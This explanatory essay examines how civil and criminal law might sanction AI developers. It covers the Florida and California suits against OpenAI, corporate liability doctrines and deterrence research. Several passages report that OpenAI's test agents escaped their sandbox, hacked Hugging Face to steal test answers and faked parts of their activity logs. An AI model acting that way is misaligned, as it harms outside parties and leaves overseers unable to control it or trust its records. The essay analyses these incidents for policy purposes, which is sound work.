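Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring of 2026 and sued the company on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI of concealing the risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings. The case is mainly about a product that children and other members of the public use, so it tests frontier safety duties less directly than California's case does. But in September Uthmeier asked the court to halt OpenAI's frontier development unless someone outside the company oversees it, which goes well beyond what Bonta has requested.

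Florida Attorney General Uthmeier has also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seeking to hold him personally liable for what Uthmeier calls his "reckless and willful conduct". The suit contains ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida's consumer-protection law reserves the $10,000 penalty for wilful violations, but counts a violation as wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was deceptive. This is much easier to prove than guilty knowledge in a criminal trial.

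Suing an executive penalizes a decision-maker directly, but the state has to connect the executive to the violation, and the chief executive of a large company may have had no part in decisions about a particular test. Altman is also rich enough that $10,000 penalties would matter to him only if there were a great many.

So far the public has seen much more come of the civil suit than of the criminal investigation. The suit has put more than 80 pages of allegations on the record and given a judge the chance to restrict OpenAI's work. The state has announced no charges from the criminal investigation, but that doesn't mean it has failed, because criminal investigators work in secret and often take years. The investigation may also have given OpenAI a reason to settle the civil case or to say as little as possible in it, though outsiders can't tell which.

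### What a civil court can order

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an injunction would do more for safety than a penalty of $400,000, but the judge would have to say exactly what OpenAI must do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" data-security programme, because nobody could tell what would count as breaking it. An order to monitor agents "adequately" would have the same flaw. It would be much easier to enforce an order to cut test machines off from the internet, record every action the agents take and have a person review serious alerts within an hour, but such specific requirements might be out of date within a year.

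A court can appoint a monitor, an independent person who checks whether the company is complying with the order and reports to the judge. The company normally pays for the monitor. METR and Redwood did similar work for OpenAI over the summer, but they and the company agreed on what they would examine. A judge could give a monitor access to every incident and let the monitor recommend changes to the order as the models change.

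Disgorgement, the surrender of profits, is hard to apply to unsafe testing. Nobody bought the pre-release model that attacked Hugging Face, so it earned nothing directly. The state would have to show that customers subscribed because of false safety promises, or that careless testing brought a later product to market sooner. Disputes over the amount might take years to resolve.

The FTC has sometimes required a company to delete technology it developed improperly. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly asking them. Everalbum had to delete the resulting models and algorithms. A court could in principle order a frontier developer to delete a model trained in violation of a safety duty. This would remove both the developer's gain and the danger, if no copies remained elsewhere. But a frontier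 model can cost billions of dollars and may have millions of users, so a judge would probably reserve deletion for a model that nobody could make safe.

Courts can enforce civil orders through contempt. If OpenAI defied an injunction, the judge could fine it daily until it complied, and could jail an executive who had the power to comply and refused. These sanctions are meant to force obedience, so they end when the company or executive obeys, and they require no criminal conviction. But some contempt fines do require a jury trial. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had fined a union $52 million for repeatedly breaking a detailed order during a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these fines were criminal, so the union should have had a jury trial. A judge who fined a developer heavily for past violations of a long list of safety instructions might face the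 same objection.

### What a conviction adds

A court can fine a convicted company and put it on probation, which for a serious federal crime can last up to five years. The conditions can include a compliance programme, regular reports and unannounced inspections. A civil judge can order similar measures through an injunction and a monitor. A conviction can also lead federal agencies to stop buying from the company, though they can do this without one if they have enough evidence of misconduct.

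Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, shows how small the difference can be. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. In 2015, the state's utility regulator imposed penalties of $1.6 billion. The next year, a federal jury convicted the company of violating pipeline-safety rules and obstructing the investigation. The judge fined it $3 million, the most the law allowed, and put it on probation for five years with an independent monitor. The civil penalty was more than 500 times the criminal fine, and no individual went to prison.

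The probation gave a federal judge unusual control over PG&E, and he questioned the company about fires and safety work unrelated to gas pipelines. But during the same five years, PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. So a court can use probation to supervise a dangerous company closely, but the supervision may fail. The judge struggled to make PG&E trim trees near its power lines, and a judge would probably find it no easier to oversee the training of an AI model.

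The obstruction conviction is probably the part of the case most relevant to AI. Employees who deliberately destroy or falsify records to impede a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, even if the underlying safety breach was not a crime. Disputes over documents withheld from a civil subpoena are usually negotiated, but forging or deleting the documents can be a crime. A legislature could therefore leave most safety duties to civil law and still use the threat of prison to protect the evidence that civil cases depend on.

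### Escalating enforcement

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes combining these tools in an enforcement pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the bottom, where they try to persuade companies to comply. If persuasion fails, they issue a warning, then seek a civil penalty, prosecute, suspend the company's licence and finally revoke it. When a company reforms, regulators move back down the pyramid.

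The reasoning comes from game theory. A company can comply or evade, and a regulator can cooperate or punish. Both do better when the company complies and the regulator cooperates than when the company evades and the regulator punishes it, because fighting is expensive. But if the regulator always cooperates, the company gains by evading. The regulator should therefore cooperate until the company evades, punish it until it stops, and then forgive it. If a company expects this, compliance is its best choice in the long run. Punishing everyone from the start would waste money on companies that were willing to comply and might make them less willing.

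Ayres and Braithwaite also recommend "enforced self-regulation", under which a company writes its own safety rules and the government punishes it for breaking them. SB 53 works in much the same way, but Ayres and Braithwaite would require the regulator to approve the rules, so a company could not escape punishment by promising very little.

A common objection to the pyramid is that the milder sanctions lose force if a company knows the government will never use the most severe one. American AI companies have no licence to revoke, and closing one down would harm its customers and, many politicians would say, help China. California also depends on the industry it is supposed to punish. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles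 Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta has sued anyway, but asking for better monitoring is very different from asking a court to shut down one of the state's most valuable companies.

It is also difficult to move up the enforcement pyramid when different offices control different sanctions. California can seek a civil penalty but cannot make the Justice Department prosecute. Florida's attorney general has both civil and criminal tools, but he started with a criminal investigation and added the civil suit later, roughly the reverse of the order Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The European Commission can move from a request for information to a fine or a restriction on the model, but it cannot escalate to criminal penalties.

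The most severe sanction could be one that the company would survive. For example, a judge could suspend the training of one model for a month, or until an independent monitor confirmed that the sandbox was secure. A developer that values a month's lead at $2 billion would lose far more from this than from any penalty in the state AI laws. The threat would also be credible, because OpenAI delayed some of its own training runs after the Hugging Face attack and survived.

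## What must be proved, and which violations deserve a conviction

A judge can pause a company's training runs without finding that anyone committed a crime. To convict the company, a prosecutor usually has to prove both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Because a company can't act or think by itself, courts look at the actions and state of mind of the people who work for it.

### How a company becomes guilty

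In American federal courts, a company can be convicted of a crime committed by almost any employee, if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld such a conviction in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), where a railway's assistant traffic manager had given illegal rebates to favoured shippers. Diamantis (2021) points out in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that the rule applies even if the employee was disobeying orders. If a junior engineer criminally falsified a safety test to keep a launch on schedule, a jury could convict the company even though its own rules forbade falsification.

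The rule normally requires one guilty employee. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what several employees knew, but few other courts have followed it. This approach could matter at OpenAI, which says that some of its leaders did not know what one of its teams had seen before the attack. Combining what they all knew might prove that the company had knowledge, but it could not prove an intention that none of them had.

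English courts have been much more reluctant to convict companies. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket chain escaped conviction for a misleading price because the store manager who made the mistake was too junior to count as the company's "directing mind". Parliament began to widen the rule in 2023, and Slabe explains that a company can now be convicted if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within the scope of their authority. An English court would therefore be less likely to convict the company of the junior engineer's crime, unless a senior manager took part in it.

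### When nobody intended the act

Both rules work well enough when people use software to commit a crime on purpose. Diamantis describes poster sellers on Amazon who agreed to fix prices and programmed their software to match one another's prices. The software then carried out most of the price-fixing, but American prosecutors had no trouble charging the executives, because the executives had designed it to collude.

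Criminal liability is hard to assign when software does something nobody asked for. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*. Without a backup driver, prosecutors might have had nobody to charge.

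The Hugging Face attack raises the same problem under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information (U.S. Code, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*). Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But the agents are not people, so prosecutors would have to find a person who intended the break-in.

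Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, given that the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He had not meant to crash them, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act required only that he intend the unauthorised access. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI, as far as outsiders know, wanted its agents to stay in the sandbox. That difference in intent is probably a good enough answer to why OpenAI hasn't been charged.

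Courts have not even settled who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes an August ruling on Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its customers. A federal appeals court thought the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. OpenAI's test had no outside customer, so a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was the user. But Perplexity's customers had sent the agent to Amazon, whereas nobody is known to have sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The ruling also concerned a preliminary injunction in a civil case, so it may not settle much.

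British law has a similar gap. Its computer-crime statute dates from 1990, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause cyber harm should itself be an offence.

These gaps could also distort companies' decisions about automation. Diamantis argues that if a company is liable for its employees' crimes but not for the same conduct by its software, it has a reason to replace the employees even where automation would not otherwise be profitable.

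### Treating an AI agent as an employee

In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes closing the gap by extending *respondeat superior* to software. An algorithm would count as "employed", and its act as the company's act, if the company had substantial control over the algorithm and claimed substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include having designed the algorithm and being able to monitor, modify, override or shut it down. Uber would meet this test for its car. A factory that bought a robot it could not alter might not meet it, although the robot's maker might.

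OpenAI would probably meet Diamantis's criteria. It had built the models, given them their task and could turn them off. It was also running the tests to learn about its own products. OpenAI could object that the attack itself didn't benefit it, since agents that steal the answers ruin the test, but Diamantis asks whether the company benefits from the algorithm's work in general.

That would establish only that OpenAI had acted. Diamantis leaves fault to a separate theory because he thinks *respondeat superior* is a poor measure of it. One alternative he mentions is to ask what state of mind an average company of the same kind would have had. Another is to ask whether the company's culture encouraged the crime. His own, developed in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, is to infer a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

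As Slabe objects, a pattern would be hard to prove because investigating even one AI incident is complicated and expensive. Even if proved, a pattern may not show intent. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times. If true, this is fairly good evidence of carelessness, but it hardly suggests that OpenAI wanted to hack anyone, so a charge of intentional access would still fail.

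Diamantis hopes that judges will adopt his rule without waiting for Congress, since judges created *respondeat superior*. That might work in civil cases. In a criminal case, the first defendant would object that nobody could have known the rule when the software acted. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar objection in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), where a state court had unexpectedly broadened a trespass law and applied the broader reading to the defendants before it. So if companies are to face prosecution for what their AI agents do, a legislature should probably enact the rule first.

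### Punishing the failure to prevent harm

Slabe would have Congress create a new offence instead. The prosecution would have to prove two elements:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Nobody would have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include using it inside the company.

The company would then have a defence if it could prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. So the AI system's conduct would count as the act, and the company's fault would depend on the quality of its safeguards.

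Slabe takes this structure from section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Britain has similar offences for bribery and tax evasion. All of these offences depend on a crime by a human being, whereas Slabe's is triggered by harm alone. He needs this change because in law an AI agent can't commit fraud, but it makes the British offences a looser precedent than they first appear.

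Slabe's American precedent is an even looser fit. He cites TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea, for failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, as proof that Congress will criminalise a failure of compliance. But to convict, the government must prove that the failure was wilful.

The reversed burden of proof is the most contentious part of the proposal. Suppose a jury thinks it 55 per cent likely that a developer's precautions were inadequate. It must acquit in an ordinary prosecution for negligence but convict under Slabe's offence, because there the company has to show that its precautions were probably reasonable. A state suing for a civil penalty would also win on this evidence, so on the issue that matters most, a conviction would be about as easy to obtain as a civil judgment. Slabe wants convictions because they express condemnation, but it is hard to see why the public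 should think worse of a convicted company than of one that lost a civil case on the same proof.

Slabe has a good reason for reversing the burden of proof: the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. American courts might also allow it. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove a partial defence, but warned that there are limits to how far legislatures can shift the burden. A developer would argue that Slabe's offence exceeds those limits, because without the defence its two elements describe a company that built a product and had an accident.

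The harm threshold would also be hard to set, and Slabe doesn't suggest a figure. A threshold of $1 billion would exclude the Hugging Face attack, which prompted his proposal. A threshold low enough to include the attack might also include an agent that accidentally deletes a customer's files.

### Liability without fault

A third proposal would remove the defence. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written after the attack, argues that a company that deploys a model should be liable, in both criminal and civil law, for the model's actions as if the company had taken them. If the crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, for instance by reading the model's recorded reasoning. The post argues that companies would then invest in preventing harm, whereas fault-based rules lead them to invest in paperwork that makes them look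 blameless.

Several readers replied that this made sense for civil liability but not for crime. One gave the example of a dog that bites someone. Its owner should pay for the stitches, and may have been negligent, but it would be absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The post's author answered that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. Another objection was that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single offence by a junior employee, so the analogy would not often lead to a conviction. A defender of the proposal pointed out that the employee could at least be prosecuted, and would lose access to the company's computers, while nothing similar has to happen to a model. That is true, but a civil injunction could take the model offline.

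The critics also kept asking for a case in which existing remedies would be too weak and a new theory of criminal liability would help. The author suggested a model that steals a competitor's research and one that takes control of a car and crashes it into someone. The victims could already sue in both cases, so the critics were more persuasive on this point. The author expected convicted companies mostly to pay fines, which were meant to make safeguards worth the money. Civil liability without fault, which Weil supports, could create the same incentive without a criminal trial.

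The best argument for the proposal is that a company liable only for negligence may avoid collecting evidence that its models are dangerous, since the evidence could later be used against it. This argument favors liability without fault over negligence, but it doesn't favor criminal penalties over civil ones. It is also weaker than it seems, because Arlen and Kraakman showed that a company liable for every violation may also have reasons not to look for such evidence.

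Judging the AI's intent would also be difficult. A jury that doesn't believe software can intend anything would always acquit, and a model's recorded reasoning may be unreliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs.

Slabe rejects strict liability for serious crimes. He argues that if the law convicted companies that were ready to prove they had done everything right, people could no longer infer much about a company's conduct from its conviction.

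All three proposals try to hold a company responsible for what its AI did. Safety duties avoid most of this difficulty because they apply to the company directly. People decide whether to run a required test, file a report or tell the truth about either, so a prosecutor has to prove only what those people did and knew.

### When officers answer for their staff

Some American laws also let prosecutors charge a senior officer who took no part in the violation. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were mislabelled, and one was weaker than it should have been. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, though nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments.

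*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors told Park they had found rats in one of its warehouses, and he relied on his staff to deal with the problem. The inspectors found rats again a few months later. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. Slabe notes that an officer can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

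The two cases apply to fewer people than executives sometimes fear. Both arose under the food and drug laws, where the offence was a misdemeanour, and Park's fine was $250. But after a large salmonella outbreak, two executives of the egg producer Quality Egg were each sentenced to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The judges disagreed about whether an officer must be at least negligent to go to prison.

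If Congress applied this doctrine to frontier AI, the head of a company's testing programme could be guilty when the company unlawfully ran a model without monitoring, whether or not that person knew. This would discourage senior people from arranging not to hear bad news. It would be harsher on an officer whose staff had taken every known precaution and still lost control of an agent. Nobody can yet guarantee that a capable model will stay in its sandbox, whereas there are known ways to keep rats out of a warehouse. The officer could claim to have been powerless, but a prosecutor would reply that the officer could always have cancelled the test.

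### A scale borrowed from water pollution

The Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, combines civil and criminal penalties for breaches of the same duties. It matches the penalty to the violator's state of mind and generally does not require proof that the pollution hurt anyone. Legislators could use it as a model for grading penalties for AI safety violations.

| Step | What the government must prove | Maximum for a first offence | Closest AI violation |
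|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A violation, without fault | $25,000 a day in the statute; over $68,000 after inflation | A late incident report |
| Negligent crime | Carelessness | $25,000 a day and one year in prison | A careless departure from a safety framework |
| Knowing crime | Knowledge of the relevant facts | $50,000 a day and three years | A knowing lie to a regulator |
| Knowing endangerment | Knowledge that the violation puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $250,000 and 15 years; $1 million for a company | A reckless release despite a known catastrophic risk |

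A late incident report belongs on the first step. The state would only have to compare two dates to prove the violation, and a daily penalty gives the company a reason to file as soon as it notices the mistake. At $68,000 a day, a report 30 days late could cost the company about $2 million, twice California's current maximum. If managers deliberately withheld the report, the case would move up to the third step.

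It is harder to decide whether a careless departure from a safety framework deserves a conviction. Under the Clean Water Act, ordinary carelessness can be enough for one. Edward Hanousek supervised a railway project in Alaska on which a digger struck an oil pipeline that workers had left unprotected, spilling oil into a river. He was at home when it happened, but he received six months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1999.

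But water permits usually contain limits that a regulator has approved, often in numbers. Frontier developers write their own frameworks, and the threat of prison would give them even more reason to promise little. A civil penalty therefore seems better for most careless departures from those frameworks, at least until a public body sets the standard. Carelessness that anyone could recognise may be an exception. One reader of the no-fault post compared OpenAI's test to starting up hundreds of earthmoving vehicles behind a chicken-wire fence and walking away. If a court found that comparison fair, a charge of criminal negligence would not seem excessive.

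A knowing lie to a regulator deserves a conviction more clearly than any other violation. The offence doesn't depend on a technical standard, the liar knows the statement is false, and civil enforcement can't work if officials can't trust what companies tell them. Such lies are already crimes in many settings. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. The Clean Water Act has a separate offence for false reports, with a maximum sentence of two years.

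But section 1001 would not normally cover a lie to a state agency about a duty that only state law imposes, such as a false incident report to California. State crimes may fill some of the gap. New York, for example, makes it a felony to knowingly file a false written statement with a public office in order to defraud the state. In California, SB 53 itself provides only a civil penalty. An AI statute could make it a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a required report, much as the early drafts of SB 1047 did.

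A prosecutor would still have to find a person who knew the truth. Suppose a company reports that an agent had no internet access, and the employee who wrote the report had copied this from an old document. The statement is false, but the employee has not lied. The prosecutor would have such a person if a manager had seen an alert showing that the agent had access and told the employee to leave it out.

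A reckless release despite a known catastrophic risk is morally the most serious of the four, but it doesn't fit the top step as Congress wrote it. Suppose a chief executive believes a warning that a model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and releases it anyway. The expected toll is 20 deaths, but the executive thinks it 98 per cent likely that nobody will be hurt, and so doesn't know that anyone is in imminent danger. A statute for AI would need a separate offence of recklessness, which means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A 2 per cent risk could be substantial if the harm would be enormous. To decide whether it was unjustifiable, a jury would also have to consider what the release was supposed to achieve.

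Existing cases suggest that juries and prosecutors would hesitate. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a burning Pinto, alleging that its executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and put savings first. The jury acquitted. Just Security contrasts this with *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which a dog killed a woman in the hallway of her apartment building. Its keeper, Marjorie Knoller, had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which her two dogs threatened people or other dogs. California's Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder if she was aware that she was endangering human life.

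An AI company that had seen dozens of agents escape would be more like Knoller than Ford in having had many specific warnings. But the earlier escapes would also have to show that lives were at risk, and an agent stealing test answers doesn't obviously show that.

The Justice Department has been cautious about charging software developers. In a 2025 speech about digital assets, a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was mainly reassuring people whose tools others had misused, so his remarks are little evidence of how the department would treat a developer that loses control of its own agents. They suggest, though, that federal prosecutors would want evidence of intent before bringing a case.

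### Condemnation and fair notice

The moral argument for conviction is that some violations are wrong even if the company is willing to pay for them. If the penalty for lying about a dangerous model is $1 million, a company may treat the fine as the price of lying and decide to pay it. It could treat a larger fine the same way. By convicting the company, a court declares that it had no right to lie at any price. This argument works well for deliberate deceit and for knowingly endangering people, but it fails for late reports. Most people who miss a deadline have done nothing that deserves public condemnation, and convicting them would make other convictions mean less.

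Condemnation is also fair only if the defendant could have known what the law required. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed a vague law against depriving others of "honest services" to cover only bribes and kickbacks. A crime of failing to take "reasonable" precautions with a frontier model might survive a vagueness challenge, since juries apply the word "reasonable" to drivers every day. But drivers broadly agree on what careful driving looks like, and AI developers have much less established practice to agree on.

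Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that the U.S. government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment" and states that experts lack agreed ways of measuring the risks. Courts could instead judge developers by the customs of their profession, as American courts often judge doctors. This would give developers better notice of what the law requires, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so they would largely be setting their own criminal standard. If none of them monitored agents during tests, for example, a developer that failed to do so would still meet the standard.

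Some cases are clear even when standards are uncertain. In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior says that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining its software. The comparison helps less with a new kind of failure, for which no standard exists yet.

Disagreement among scientists also makes blame uncertain. Recklessness depends on what the defendant actually believed, so an executive who sincerely dismisses warnings about catastrophe is not reckless, however foolish the dismissal. An executive who takes the warnings seriously, pays for a study and records a 2 per cent risk has created the prosecution's main evidence. A law that punished only recklessness could therefore be hardest on the companies that think most carefully about danger. Negligence would avoid this, because it depends on what a sensible developer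 would have believed. But the jury would then need a standard of sensible belief, and even leading researchers disagree widely about catastrophic risk.

Legislators could reduce both problems by attaching criminal penalties to specific acts. Choi recommends compiling a list of the worst practices in AI development, as some organisations have done for cybersecurity. Such a list might include testing a model's hacking ability on internet-connected machines with no one monitoring the test. A regulator could also warn a company in writing that a practice breaks the law. A manager who read the warning and continued the practice could not plausibly claim a lack of notice, and the prosecutor would not need to settle any scientific dispute to prove what the manager knew.

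## Evidence on whether sanctions change what companies do

No published study appears to measure how penalties for breaking AI safety duties affect developers. California's law is less than a year old, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. The evidence therefore comes from other industries, mainly research on pollution, workplace safety and financial crime. It is much more informative about the effects of inspecting factories than of convicting companies.

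### Reviews of corporate crime

The broadest review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate offending, which it defined to include civil and regulatory violations as well as crimes. It tried to average the studies' results (a meta-analysis), but many studies left out the necessary figures, so most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies.

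Of the 25 average effects in the review, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result so large. Across ten studies of companies, the average correlation between punishment and compliance was 0.083, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in companies' behaviour and could easily be due to chance. The estimate from another five studies was so imprecise that punishment might have cut offending dramatically or increased it. The review therefore doesn't establish whether punishment works.

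It also can't show whether criminal punishment works better than a civil penalty, because it groups guilty verdicts, prosecutions, jail sentences and fines together.

The most consistent results came from studies of several measures at once, such as inspections combined with sanctions. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in 80 effects from 58 studies. It recommends regular inspections, some education for the industry and a mixture of enforcement tools. Braithwaite (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016) considers these conclusions credible within the limits of the data, though he is hardly neutral, since his own enforcement pyramid prescribes a mixture of tools. He adds that researchers still have to work out which mixture is best.

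This pattern could also be a result of how the studies measured people's views. Some of them added together people's answers about the chance of prosecution and the chance of inspection. A score based on several questions is usually more reliable than a single answer, so it may correlate better with behaviour even if combining the tools has no extra effect.

Research design affects the results too. Simpson and colleagues found that studies without statistical controls tended to report stronger deterrence, as did older studies. But other biases make deterrence look weaker. Regulators punish the worst companies most, which can make punishment look like a cause of offending. Enforcement also uncovers violations that would have stayed hidden, so recorded violations can rise while actual violations fall. If California began penalising developers for concealing incidents and reported incidents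 doubled, the law might well be working.

Some of the same researchers now doubt that such different studies should be averaged together. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (2018), Rorie, Alper and colleagues call meta-analysis problematic for a subject as loosely defined as corporate crime. The term covers both price-fixing and a leaking pipe, and there is little reason to expect the same penalty to prevent both. Only about 7.5 per cent of the effects in the 2014 review concerned workplace or consumer safety, the subjects closest to AI safety.

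### Random inspections

Inspectors usually choose where to go, which makes their effect hard to measure. Suppose a factory that normally has five accidents a year has an unlucky year with ten. An inspector visits, and the next year there are five again. The inspection seems to have halved the accidents, even though it had no effect. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons between inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

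California's workplace-safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers found no discernible harm to jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

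This is the strongest evidence that enforcement can make workplaces safer, but it doesn't show which part of an inspection causes the improvement. An inspector finds hazards, tells the employer about them and may impose a fine. An employer who had never noticed an unguarded saw might fix it once told, even without the threat of a fine. AI developers would probably learn less from an inspector, because they usually know their own test environments better than a visiting official does, but they would still have to consider the higher chance of getting caught.

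### Fines for pollution

Pollution research has gone further in separating the effects of fines from those of inspections. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed studies of how plants behave after regulators act in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*. They concluded that enforcement reduces violations at the targeted plant and at other plants. They stress that it also significantly reduces emissions, so companies are doing more than improving their paperwork.

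In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Inspections that didn't lead to a fine had no detectable effect on the statewide rate. They think the other mills had learned that the regulator was willing to punish violators.

If AI developers react in the same way, California's first penalty under SB 53 could have a larger effect than its size suggests, because every developer would learn from it that someone reads the reports. But the effect would be limited, because a $1 million penalty is too small to deter a lucrative violation, even if the penalty is certain.

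A survey of 233 manufacturing firms gives weaker evidence that companies learn from one another's punishments. Firms that recalled more enforcement actions against others were more likely to say they had improved their environmental performance. The draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, a later study by Johnson (2017), points out that the causation could run the other way, since firms that care about the environment may pay more attention to such news.

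Most of this research offers little evidence on criminal cases, partly because there are few of them. In the 2011 fiscal year, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency carried out 19,000 inspections and completed 3,241 civil cases but only 250 criminal ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. A later survey, Shimshack's *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, again finds important deterrent effects but concludes that deterrence alone cannot explain how companies behave.

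### Publicity without a conviction

Slabe's case for convicting companies depends heavily on stigma, but the best evidence on stigma comes from a policy that involved no convictions. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. OSHA also did not disclose the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it.

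*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity affected other employers. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. The effect weakened with distance but extended as far as 50 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. In a 2017 draft, he had conservatively estimated 40 or more, so the exact figure is less reliable than the finding that publicity helped.

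Employers had good reason to fear the publicity. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

However, compliance improved only in areas with strong unions. Johnson argues that this is because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. AI companies have few union members, but their researchers are hard to replace. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. This showed that they had bargaining power, but they used it to support an executive rather than to demand safer practices.

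OSHA was also telling local newspapers about violations that hardly anyone knew of. The Hugging Face attack was international news before any government had acted, so an official announcement would have added little. Publicity would probably have more effect on a developer that had secretly skipped a test.

Because employers on either side of the cutoff paid similar penalties, Johnson's study comes close to separating the effect of publicity from that of the fine. It suggests that a government can create some of the stigma Slabe wants by issuing a press release. A conviction might create more, but the study provides no evidence on this because OSHA's penalties were civil.

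### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine for lateness and four did not, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*. More parents arrived late once they could be fined, and lateness didn't fall when the centres dropped the fine.

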